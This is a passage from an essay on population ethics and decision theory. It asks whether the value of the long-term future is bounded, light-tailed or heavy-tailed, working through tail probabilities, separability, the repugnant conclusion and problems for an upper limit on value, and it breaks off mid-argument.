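# Is the moral value of outcomes bounded, light-tailed or heavy-tailed?

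## What bounded, light-tailed and heavy-tailed value mean

Moral theories disagree about how much better an outcome becomes as the amount of good in it grows. On total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, a future with a million times as many equally happy people is a million times as good. On other theories, extra good adds less and less value as the total grows, and on some of these, value has an upper limit. The disagreement rarely matters in everyday choices, where the amounts of good at stake are roughly similar, but it matters a great deal for the long-term future, because a civilisation might last a few centuries on one planet or spread across billions of galaxies.

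There is also a disagreement about how value is spread out. Perhaps most futures, and most ways of spending a given stock of resources, come out about equally good. Or perhaps nearly all the value sits in a few extreme cases. Discussions of these matters often run three questions together:

- Does the value function have a limit? A value function is a numerical ranking of outcomes in which one gamble is better than another just when its expected value is higher. Value is bounded if no possible outcome can push it past some fixed limit, and linear if it grows in proportion to the amount of good. This is a question about ethics.
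- How heavy is the tail of the probability distribution over the value of the future? The answer depends on ethics and also on beliefs about what is likely to happen.
- How unequal is the value of different uses of the same resources? Moral value per unit of resources is called efficiency here, and the issue is whether a few uses are vastly more efficient than the rest.

An answer to one of these questions need not determine the answer to another. Someone can hold that value is linear and still see little chance of enormous value, because they are nearly certain that humanity will stay on Earth at about its present numbers. It is also possible to believe that value has a low limit and that one way of using a planet is a thousand times as efficient as another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard a near-best future is to reach, allows for this second combination.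 It adds that if value has a limit, a society could make up for inefficient use by using more resources.

### Expected value and the value scale

The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i \, v(x_i)$$

A 10% chance of an outcome worth 50, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, has an expected value of 5. This calculation is meaningful only if the values represent more than a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, because any increasing list of numbers would represent the ranking equally well.

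Preferences between gambles supply the missing information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. If the traveller likes a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has the value 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

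John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such a scale exists. It does if the ranking of gambles meets four conditions:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: for any three gambles in order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
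- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Philosophers dispute all of these to some degree, completeness perhaps most often. A person may have no view on whether teaching two more people to read is better than helping two more people live to sixty.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to whole futures, with moral betterness in place of a traveller's tastes. They give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. "Best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go. Any other future $F$ then gets its value from the gamble that is exactly as good as $F$:

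$$v(F) = p \quad \text{when } F \text{ is exactly as good as a chance } p \text{ of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise}$$

So a best feasible future is more than twice as good as $F$ if and only if a coin flip between it and extinction is better than $F$ for certain. In one illustration, they value common-sense utopia, a free and happy society of a hundred billion people at any time, at 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Common-sense utopia for certain is then better than a 79% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise on the bounded view, but worse than a 1 in 5,000 chance of it on the unbounded view.

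In the opening essay of the series, for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill used the same scale to estimate the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century. He described a value below 0.1 as close to his own view.

Calling a gamble more valuable doesn't settle whether anyone should take it, since someone may think it wrong to run such risks on other people's behalf. The top of the scale is 1 even for linear value, because the resources within reach are finite (Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies), so the 1 doesn't imply that value is bounded. A bounded value function has a limit that would hold however many galaxies there were.

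### Light and heavy tails

For an uncertain quantity $X$, the tail function gives the probability that $X$ exceeds $x$, written $\Pr(X > x)$. It falls towards zero as $x$ grows, and the weight of the tail is a matter of how fast it falls. But "heavy" invites the question that Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, put to it: heavier than what? Their answer, the standard one in probability theory, is the exponential distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every rate $\mu > 0$,

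$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty$$

In words, however slow an exponential decline one picks, the tail at some point lies above it by any factor one likes. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed, and its tail falls at least exponentially fast. (Usage varies a lot. Some writers keep "heavy-tailed" for power laws only, and Moorhouse and MacAskill write "fat-tailed".)

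Four distributions cover most of what follows. The normal distribution is the bell curve, with a tail that shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. The exponential shrinks like $e^{-x}$ and marks the boundary. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. A Pareto distribution has a power-law tail:

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{a} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_m$$

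Here $x_m$ is the smallest possible value and $a$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite if $a$ is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if $a$ is 2 or less.

To compare them fairly, give all four a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. (For the Pareto distribution this requires an index of about 2.41 and a minimum of about 0.59.) The chances of exceeding 3, 10 and 100 times the mean are then:

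| Distribution | Above 3 | Above 10 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | about $10^{-2131}$ |
| Exponential | 5.0% | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Lognormal | 4.1% | $7.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Pareto | 1.9% | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Of the four distributions, the Pareto has the smallest chance of producing a value above three times the mean. At a hundred times the mean, its chance is still about 1 in 245,000, while the normal distribution's is practically zero. Ordinary experience of a quantity consists mostly of values near the middle, so it can be a poor guide to the tail.

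The lognormal distribution has a tail heavier than any exponential and lighter than any power law. It also shows how multiplying light-tailed quantities can produce a heavy tail, and two factors are enough. In the lecture *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman multiplied two independent exponential quantities. The product exceeds $x$ whenever both factors exceed $\sqrt{x}$. If both rates are 1, this happens with probability $e^{-2\sqrt{x}}$, which falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$.

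### Why one term dominates a large sum

Wierman's lecture also illustrates how heavy tails affect totals. Suppose fifty students report their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000. The likely explanation for the total height is that many of the students are a little over six feet tall, whereas one celebrity with about a million followers probably accounts for most of the follower total.

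This follows from comparing two ways a pair of independent terms can add up to a large total $t$. Either one term is about $t$ and the other is of typical size, or both are about $t/2$.

When two normal terms sum to a large total $t$, the probability that one term supplies nearly all of it is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, while the probability that each supplies about half is roughly $e^{-t^2/4}$, which is far larger. With exponential terms, both probabilities are roughly $e^{-t}$, and every split of the total is equally likely. With Pareto terms, one large term is more likely than two half-sized ones. For example, with an index of 1.5, a minimum of 1 and a total of 1,000, the chance that one of the two terms exceeds 1,000 is about $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. The chance that both exceed 500 is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, nearly 8,000 times smaller.

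For $n$ independent terms from the same distribution, the general statement is

$$\Pr(X_1 + \dots + X_n > t) \approx n \Pr(X_1 > t) \quad \text{for large } t$$

Distributions with this property are called subexponential. They include the Pareto and the lognormal, though not quite every heavy-tailed distribution.

Expected value also sums the values of possible outcomes, weighted by probability. With a heavy tail, unlikely, extreme outcomes can contribute a large share of that sum. If the Pareto index is 1.5, the best 1% of outcomes contribute about 22% of the expected value.

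### What diminishing returns do to a tail

Diminishing returns often don't remove the extremes. Let $W$ be the total amount of good in an outcome, before any function turns it into value, and suppose that $W$ is Pareto with minimum 1 and index 1.5, so that $\Pr(W > x) = x^{-1.5}$ for $x \geq 1$. We can then apply four value functions to $W$.

If value is linear, it simply equals $W$ and has the same heavy tail, with a mean of 3 and infinite variance.

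If value is $\sqrt{W}$, returns diminish steeply: ten thousand times as much good is only a hundred times as valuable. But $\sqrt{W}$ exceeds $x$ exactly when $W$ exceeds $x^2$, so

$$\Pr(\sqrt{W} > x) = (x^2)^{-1.5} = x^{-3}$$

The tail is still a power law, now with index 3. Taking the square root makes the variance finite, but value remains heavy-tailed. More generally, if $W$ has index $a$, then $W^b$ has index $a/b$ for any positive $b$, so its tail is still heavy.

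If value is $\log W$, the tail does become light. The logarithm exceeds $x$ when $W$ exceeds $e^x$, which gives

$$\Pr(\log W > x) = (e^x)^{-1.5} = e^{-1.5x}$$

This is an exponential distribution, right on the boundary. Value here has no upper limit, so light-tailed and bounded are different things.

If value is $W/(1+W)$, it is bounded. It approaches 1 as $W$ grows but never reaches it, so the probability that value exceeds 1 is zero whatever the distribution of $W$.

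The tail of value therefore depends on both the tail of $W$ and the shape of the value function. If $W$ is lognormal, every positive power of $W$ is also lognormal, so its square root is still heavy-tailed. Increasing returns can turn a light tail into a heavy one. If $W$ is exponential with rate 1, it is light-tailed, but $W^2$ exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, so $W^2$ is heavy-tailed.

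The weight of the tail also doesn't determine how close a typical future comes to the best. Suppose extinction has $W = 0$ and the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of this Pareto distribution, where $W$ is about 464. The median future has $W$ of about 1.59. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, the median scores 0.003 if value is linear in $W$, 0.06 if it is the square root of $W$, and 0.61 if it is $W/(1+W)$. Because $\log W$ falls to minus infinity at extinction, the logarithmic case uses $\log(1+W)$ instead. Value is still light-tailed, but the median future scores only 0.15, so a typical future can miss most of the feasible value even when the tail is light.

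### Which probabilities, and over what range

A tail is a property of a probability distribution, so it depends on how likely outcomes are as well as how valuable they are. Imagine a civilisation that doubles in size every era until something permanently stops its growth. If the chance of stopping is 3/4 in each era, its final size has a power-law tail with index 2. If the chance is 7/8, the index is 3. The possible sizes and their values are the same in both cases. Two people who disagree about whether the value of the future is heavy-tailed may therefore agree entirely on ethics and differ only about the chance of stopping.

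So it helps to check which distribution an author has in mind. The Forethought essay defines the best feasible future using the probabilities of an observer who knows much more than anyone today but still can't predict how chaotic processes will turn out. Its discussion of how large a target great futures are assumes that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes as such. The tail could look quite different if people started aiming at the extremes. A distribution over uses of resources also depends on whether every physically possible use counts equally or is weighted by how likely anyone is to choose it.

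The other caution is that a quantity with a maximum is never heavy-tailed by the formal definition, because the chance of exceeding the maximum is zero. Taken literally, this would rule out heavy-tailed value, since finite resources cap the feasible amount of good. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, faced the same problem when studying errors in the scores used to train language models, which can take only finitely many values. They call a distribution *effectively* heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

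The same allowance makes sense for bounded value functions with a high limit. Keep $W$ as before, with index 1.5, but let value be $W/(1 + W/K)$ with $K$ equal to one million, so value never reaches a million. The chance that value exceeds 1,000 is within 0.2% of what it would be if value were linear in $W$. At 100,000 the chance is about 15% lower, and at 500,000 about 65% lower. The difference becomes drastic only near the limit. If $K$ is 1 instead, value flattens almost from the start. Whether a limit matters in practice depends on how high it is relative to the amounts of good that are feasible.

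## How value might grow with the size of the future

The value functions in the examples above were arbitrary. Moral philosophers have defended specific ones, which fall roughly into three families: value may grow in proportion to the total amount of good, grow ever more slowly, or approach a limit. Most of the arguments come from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people.

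### Linear value and the argument from separability

Total utilitarianism is the simplest linear view. If $n$ people ever live, and person $i$ has lifetime welfare $w_i$, then

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = n \times \bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is average welfare. The formula assumes that welfare has a meaningful zero, so that a life at zero adds nothing.

Several rival views are just as linear in the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cover them with one formula, in which a function $f$ turns each person's welfare into a contribution and the contributions add up:

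$$V = \sum_i f(w_i)$$

Total utilitarianism has $f(w) = w$. Critical-level utilitarianism has $f(w) = w - c$, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above the critical level $c$. Prioritarianism uses a curved $f$, so a given improvement counts for more the worse off the person is. On all of these additive views, a million people at the same level of welfare contribute a million times as much as one of them.

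The main argument for additive views starts from an objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a happy child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because if their lives were very good, the child may lower the average. It seems absurd that their welfare should bear on the decision. Jeff McMahan raised the objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit made the Egyptians the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

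A principle that rules out this kind of dependence is separability. Suppose a group $Z$ will exist whatever anyone does, and the choice is between adding population $X$ and adding population $Y$. Then

$$X + Z \text{ is better than } Y + Z \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X \text{ is better than } Y$$

Suppose that raising one existing person's welfare from 1 to 2 is exactly as good as creating one new happy person. If separability holds, the two remain equally good however many other people there are. Relative to that welfare increase, the billionth happy person is therefore worth as much as the first, which is why separability pushes towards linearity.

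Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, list the other assumptions the full result needs: anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare), completeness, continuity, and the Pareto principle (making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement). Together with separability, these yield an additive view. They credit the result to work by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, and more recently Teruji Thomas. The result leaves the choice of $f$ open. Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, argued that a further axiom about individuals settles it in favour of simply adding up welfare.

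John Broome reached a similar conclusion in *Weighing Lives* (2004). As Garrett Cullity's review explains, Broome values a population by adding up the amounts by which people's lifetime welfare exceeds a neutral level, at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The book's chapter *Separability of Lives* distinguishes two principles. Separability of lives applies when the same people exist in every outcome, and Broome argues for it from the idea that what is better for people is better overall. Separability of people is stronger because it also covers cases where someone might not exist. Only the stronger principle bears on how value grows with the number of people, and it needs its own defence. Even the assumption that people's lives are separable is a substantive one, as Broome says in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*.

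The Egyptian example probably establishes less than full separability. Tarsney and colleagues point out that someone could object to inequality only between people who have some significant relationship, such as belonging to the same political community. On such a view it might be bad to create a person who would be much worse off than their neighbours, which doesn't sound absurd the way consulting Egyptologists does. But for the long-term future, it may be enough if separability holds between unrelated people. Societies in galaxies that never interact are about as unrelated as societies can be, so it would be odd if the value of one depended on how many others there were.

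An additive ranking also doesn't imply that value is linear in total welfare. Separability, as stated, applies only to outcomes that are certain, and any increasing function of total welfare ranks those outcomes in the same order. Someone could therefore accept the argument so far and still hold that value has an upper limit.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) closes the gap with a principle about risk. In its motivating example, Bob is certain to exist and Ann is not. Let a coin decide between the two possible states:

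| | Ann, either option | Bob, first option | Bob, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Tails | does not exist | 7 | 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has a half chance of 1 under either option, and his other half chance is of 7 under the first and 9 under the second. The second option therefore seems better, and it also ranks higher if value is linear, with an expected total of 5.5 against 4.5. But if value is $W/(1+W)$, where $W$ is total welfare, the first option has an expected value of 0.77 and the second only 0.70. This bounded function ranks the first option higher, even though it gives the only affected person worse prospects, because Bob gets his higher welfare in the second option when Ann also exists and adds to the total.

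The paper's central axiom, Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals, rules this out. It applies only to people who are certain to exist, so it doesn't require us to judge whether existing is better for a person than not existing. A defender of an upper limit could answer that the second option risks a world with a total of only 1, and that avoiding such a poor world is worth something. That answer isn't crazy, but it means making Bob's prospects worse without benefiting anyone else.

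### What is at stake if value is linear

If value is linear, the size of the universe becomes morally important. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps $10^{42}$ operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about $10^{17}$ or fewer. So the supercluster could support

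$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay costs $10^{38}$ lives. That is about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to $10^{29}$.

A second estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't require simulated people to be possible or to count morally. If ten billion people lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold $10^{23}$ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than $10^{13}$ lives.

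Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential), rather than to speed up settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people's actions now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. Losing one percentage point of the chance of a billion-year future is as bad as delaying it by ten million years.

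Bostrom has to assume that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that future goods don't count for much less because they come later. He doesn't have to assume utilitarianism, and welfare could include friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty. The first assumption can also be relaxed. If part of what is good is diversity, which a large population may already have nearly exhausted, and another part grows in proportion to numbers, the proportional part makes up nearly all the value in a large enough future. Total value then still grows almost linearly with population.

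More recent estimates of the available resources are larger. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly $10^{22}$, a billion times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster. Forethought's earlier essay *No Easy Eutopia* calculates that, with about 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

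Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people. A best feasible future that used every accessible star system, at Bostrom's conservative density of ten billion people each, would have $10^{32}$ people. If welfare and duration were equal, common-sense utopia would score about $10^{-21}$ on the scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Moorhouse and MacAskill gave it 0.0001 to illustrate an unbounded view, which is $10^{17}$ times as high.

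### When extra lives add less and less

Many philosophers reject total utilitarianism because of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with superb lives, each with a welfare of 100, have a total welfare of $10^{12}$. A population whose lives are all barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.1, has a higher total if it contains more than ten trillion people, so total utilitarianism ranks it as better. For any starting population, however large and happy, total utilitarianism ranks some larger population of barely worthwhile lives as better.

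A positive critical level avoids this. If the critical level is 1, each life at 0.1 subtracts 0.9, so adding more of them makes things worse. But the view also implies what Cullity calls the negative repugnant conclusion, that for any number of people suffering atrociously, some larger number living just below the critical level would be worse. The higher the level, the better those lives are and the harder this is to accept.

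Variable-value views instead let extra people count for less as the population grows. Thomas Hurka introduced them in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name "Theory X′". (Parfit had used "Theory X" for the theory, still undiscovered, that would solve the problems of population ethics.) In the simpler version that Tarsney and Thomas define,

$$V = \bar{w} \times g(n)$$

where $g$ rises with the number of people but flattens towards an upper limit. As utilitarianism.net's article *Population Ethics* puts it, such theories approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

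For example, let $g(n) = n/(1 + n/K)$ with $K$ equal to ten billion, so $g$ never reaches ten billion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each then have a value of $5 \times 10^{11}$. A population with a welfare of 0.1 each has a value below $10^9$ no matter how many people it contains, so it is always less valuable than the first population.

Avoiding the repugnant conclusion here requires a limit on $g$. If $g(n)$ were $\sqrt{n}$, extra people would still count for less and less, but more than $10^{16}$ lives at 0.1 would be better than the ten billion superb ones. Without a limit, diminishing returns only raise the number of mediocre lives that the repugnant conclusion requires.

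In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), Theodore Sider considered, but did not endorse, another way of building in diminishing returns. The view orders the lives worth living from best to worst and gives each one a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the total value of lives with a welfare of 0.1 never exceeds 0.2, however many there are. The trouble is that the best-off people get the most weight. Two people at 10 have a value of 15, while one at 13 and one at 5 have a value of 15.5, so the more unequal outcome counts as better despite its lower total welfare.

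Variable-value views have their own problems. Once $g$ is nearly flat, they rank outcomes almost entirely by average welfare, which can favour adding a bad life over adding good ones. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people have a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks the first addition above the second, an implication known as the sadistic conclusion. Variable-value views also violate separability, since the value of a new life depends on who else exists.

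Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other plausible principle. The repugnant conclusion is therefore a reason to doubt linear value, but a weaker one than if some rival view had no comparable problem.

A future can be large because it lasts a long time or because many people live at once, and a view can treat the two differently. The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed adding up the average welfare of each generation. Value is then linear in the number of generations, but doubling the number of people in every generation adds nothing. Economists who model climate policy often use similar sums. Tarsney and colleagues found a problem with this view that looks decisive. Suppose one generation contains two people with welfare 21 and 31,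 and the next contains one person with welfare 11, so the averages add up to 37. If everyone is instead worse off by 1 and the person who was at 21 is born a generation later, the first generation's average becomes 30 and the second's becomes 15, for a sum of 45. The view counts this as an improvement, although it is worse for all three people.

### Diminishing returns within a life

Diminishing returns to resources within a single life do not imply that extra lives have diminishing value. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. That concerns how resources turn into welfare, so a total utilitarian can accept it and still hold that value grows linearly with the number of equally good lives.

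Suppose a person with resources $r$ has a welfare of $\sqrt{r}$. If $n$ people share resources $R$ equally, their total welfare is

$$n \times \sqrt{R/n} = \sqrt{nR}$$

With a fixed population, four times the resources only doubles the total. But if the population also grows fourfold, the total quadruples. A civilisation that spreads to new stars can create new people there instead of making existing people ever richer. The same is true of prioritarianism. Its curved function gives less value to each further gain to the same person, but it gives the ten-billionth person at a given level of wellbeing as much weight as the first.

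Returns within a life matter much more for someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway. On this view, a galaxy's worth of resources is valuable only if these people live to use it and can benefit much from it. Bostrom thinks they might, since advanced technology could lengthen lives and expand mental capacities, and nobody knows whether the benefits of doing so would diminish as sharply as those of money. If they don't, the stakes could be astronomical on this view too.

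### An upper limit on total value

The third family keeps total welfare as the measure of how much good there is, but caps what it can be worth. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines bounded total utilitarianism as

$$V = f\left(\sum_i w_i\right)$$

where $f$ always increases but has an upper limit. Its example is the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, which rises in almost a straight line near zero and then flattens towards 1. To set the limit at any level $L$, we can use $V = L \tanh(W/L)$. Small amounts of good then have about the same value as on the linear view, and no amount is worth more than $L$.

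Let the total welfare in common-sense utopia be one unit. Futures of different sizes then have these values:

| Total welfare $W$ | Linear | Square root | Limit of 1 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.999999996 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | almost exactly 1 | just under 1,000 |
| $10^9$ | $10^9$ | 31,623 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1,000,000 |

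With the low limit, ten common-sense utopias are nearly as good as a billion. The difference is about 4 billionths of the limit, so going from ten to a billion wouldn't be worth an extra extinction risk of even one in a hundred million. With the high limit, value stays within 0.4% of linear up to 100,000 units, but at a billion units it is a thousandth of the linear value.

This kind of limit doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. Because $f$ always increases, a higher total is always better, if only slightly. Bounded total utilitarianism therefore ranks outcomes that are certain the same way total utilitarianism does, and differs only in how it ranks gambles. The arguments for it are also about gambles, including that it resists fanaticism. A variable-value view addresses a different worry, that large numbers of mediocre lives could outweigh fewer excellent ones.

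A view can limit how much population size adds to value without limiting value itself. *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (Rozendal 2019) reports a result by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord that contrasts total utilitarianism, which is unbounded in population size, with the average and variable-value views, which are bounded in it. But average utilitarianism doesn't limit how high average welfare can be. If a life could be a million times as good as the best lives today, a world of such lives would be a million times as valuable as a world of today's best lives. Average utilitarianism is therefore bounded only if individual welfare is. The same is true of a variable-value view, because it multiplies average welfare, $\bar{w}$, by $g$.

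Average utilitarianism is still insensitive to numbers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another leaves them as they are and creates new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism prefers the second option if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. Average utilitarianism prefers the first however many people the second creates, because the first raises the average to 2 and the second always leaves it below 1.5.

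### Common-sense utopia or a small chance of the best future

These views differ sharply over whether to choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia or a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term. The guarantee is better if common-sense utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future.

Take the earlier estimate that the best feasible future contains $10^{21}$ times as much welfare. The verdicts are then:

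| View | Value of common-sense utopia, as a share of the best | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $10^{-21}$ | Gamble |
| Square root of $W$ | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | Gamble |
| $\log(1 + W)$ | 0.014 | Guarantee |
| Bounded, limit of 1 | 0.76 | Guarantee |
| Bounded, limit of 1,000,000 | $10^{-6}$ | Gamble |
| Variable-value, with $g$ as above and equal average welfare | at least 0.9 | Guarantee |

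On the linear view, the gamble is $10^{18}$ times as good as the guarantee. It would still be better if the estimate of $10^{21}$ were too high by a very large factor. For example, if the best feasible future filled only a single galaxy, the gamble would be tens of millions of times as good.

Diminishing returns have to be extremely steep for the guarantee to be the better option. If value is $W^b$, $b$ has to be below 1/7, which means that ten million times as much good is less than ten times as valuable. If value instead has an upper limit and follows $\tanh$, the guarantee is better only if that limit is below about 1,000 common-sense utopias.

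The guarantee surely seems better to most people. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the common-sense view strongly, saying that no possible future is good enough to justify the gamble. Taken at face value, the preference for the guarantee refutes linear value, which favours the gamble. But it is compatible with a logarithmic function that has no limit, and with limits anywhere from a fraction of common-sense utopia to nearly a thousand times it. Preferring the guarantee to a more extreme gamble constrains the limit less. Preferring it to a 0.001% chance, a version in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, only requires a limit below about 100,000 times common-sense utopia, while preferring it to a coin flip requires one below about 1.8 times.

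The intuition may also reflect objections to killing people or imposing risks on them, rather than the value of the outcomes. Near-term extinction would kill everyone now alive, and it seems wrong to impose a 99.9% risk of death on billions of people who haven't agreed to it. To set these objections aside, suppose the present generation would live out full lives either way, and the gamble would affect only what happens after them. If the guarantee seems less obviously better in that version, the objections explain part of the original reaction.

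Defenders of linear value also offer the explanation that people are bad at responding to scale. Forethought's essay cites evidence that people's willingness to pay for charitable work is often insensitive to how much good the work does. Someone who barely feels the difference between a thousand lives and a million is unlikely to feel a factor of $10^{21}$. The extra people in a vast future would be glad to be alive, but a larger society needn't be any better for those who would have existed anyway. The essay therefore suggests that nobody in a small utopia would notice anything missing.

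This explanation considerably weakens the evidence for a low limit. It doesn't provide evidence for linear value, because a faculty that can't distinguish $10^9$ from $10^{21}$ can't show that the second is a trillion times better. Support for linear value has to come from elsewhere, mainly from separability.

I also doubt that enormous numbers explain the whole reaction.

Linear value still favours the 0.1% chance, by 2 to 1, when the prize is 2,000 common-sense utopias around neighbouring stars instead of the best feasible future. It also favours a coin flip between three common-sense utopias and extinction over one such utopia for certain, by 1.5 to 1. Many people would presumably still choose the guarantee in the second case, and trouble imagining large numbers is unlikely to explain their choice, since the gamble involves only three utopias. A defender of linear value has to say either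 that these people are misjudging the value of two more utopias or that they are reacting to the risk itself.

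## Two problems for an upper limit on value

An upper limit on value would explain why a guaranteed utopia seems better than a small chance of a vastly larger one. Total utilitarians can adopt a limit with little change to their view, because bounded total utilitarianism still ranks outcomes that are certain by their total welfare. But the limit causes two problems, one because that total includes people in other galaxies whom nobody here can affect, and the other because it includes suffering as well as happiness.

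### Lives in another galaxy

If value has an upper limit, further good adds almost no value to a universe that already contains a great deal of good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this hard to accept. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty wouldn't be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

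A defender of an upper limit has a good answer to this problem if the amount of distant good is known. That good shrinks the value of every modest improvement by the same factor. Helping two hundred million people is still about twice as good as helping one hundred million, so nobody should act differently.

The answer stops working once people are unsure how much distant good there is. Beckstead and Thomas show this with three prospects. Their target is timidity, the view that sometimes no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability, and an upper limit implies timidity. To put numbers on their case, let value be $\tanh(W)$, with total welfare $W$ in units of one common-sense utopia, so that the limit is 1. The table gives the number of utopias in each state:

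| Prospect | Probability 1/2 | Probability half a trillionth | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 15 + 15 trillion | 0 | 0 |

Compared with A, prospect C adds a trillion times as much good as B does, with a trillion times the probability. But the value of 15 utopias is already within two parts in ten trillion of the limit, so C adds only about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ to expected value, while B adds $5 \times 10^{-13}$, more than five times as much.

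Now suppose that the 15 utopias in the first column are in another galaxy and have an even chance of existing whatever anyone here does. Doing nothing leads to A. Choosing B creates 15 utopias here with a probability of half a trillionth, and choosing C creates 15 trillion with a probability of one half. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, C would add a trillion times as much value as B. The even chance of life there reverses the comparison, although none of the options affects those lives.

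A defender can argue that B does good only when the other galaxy is empty, and that it is the only option that reduces the chance of a universe with nothing good in it, the outcome most worth avoiding. This defense is coherent, but B reduces that chance by only half a trillionth, and choosing it means giving up an even chance of 15 trillion utopias. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they object to violations as large as this one.

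The unaffected lives can also be in the past. In a case called Lingering Doubt, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the ancestors did live well. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. An upper limit can favour the second policy, because benefits add almost no value if the past was good but much more if it was terrible.

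### How a large background straightens the curve

An upper limit may also make less practical difference than it seems to. Let $Z$ be the total welfare of everyone humanity can't affect, and $x$ the amount that humanity adds. Then the value of the universe is approximately

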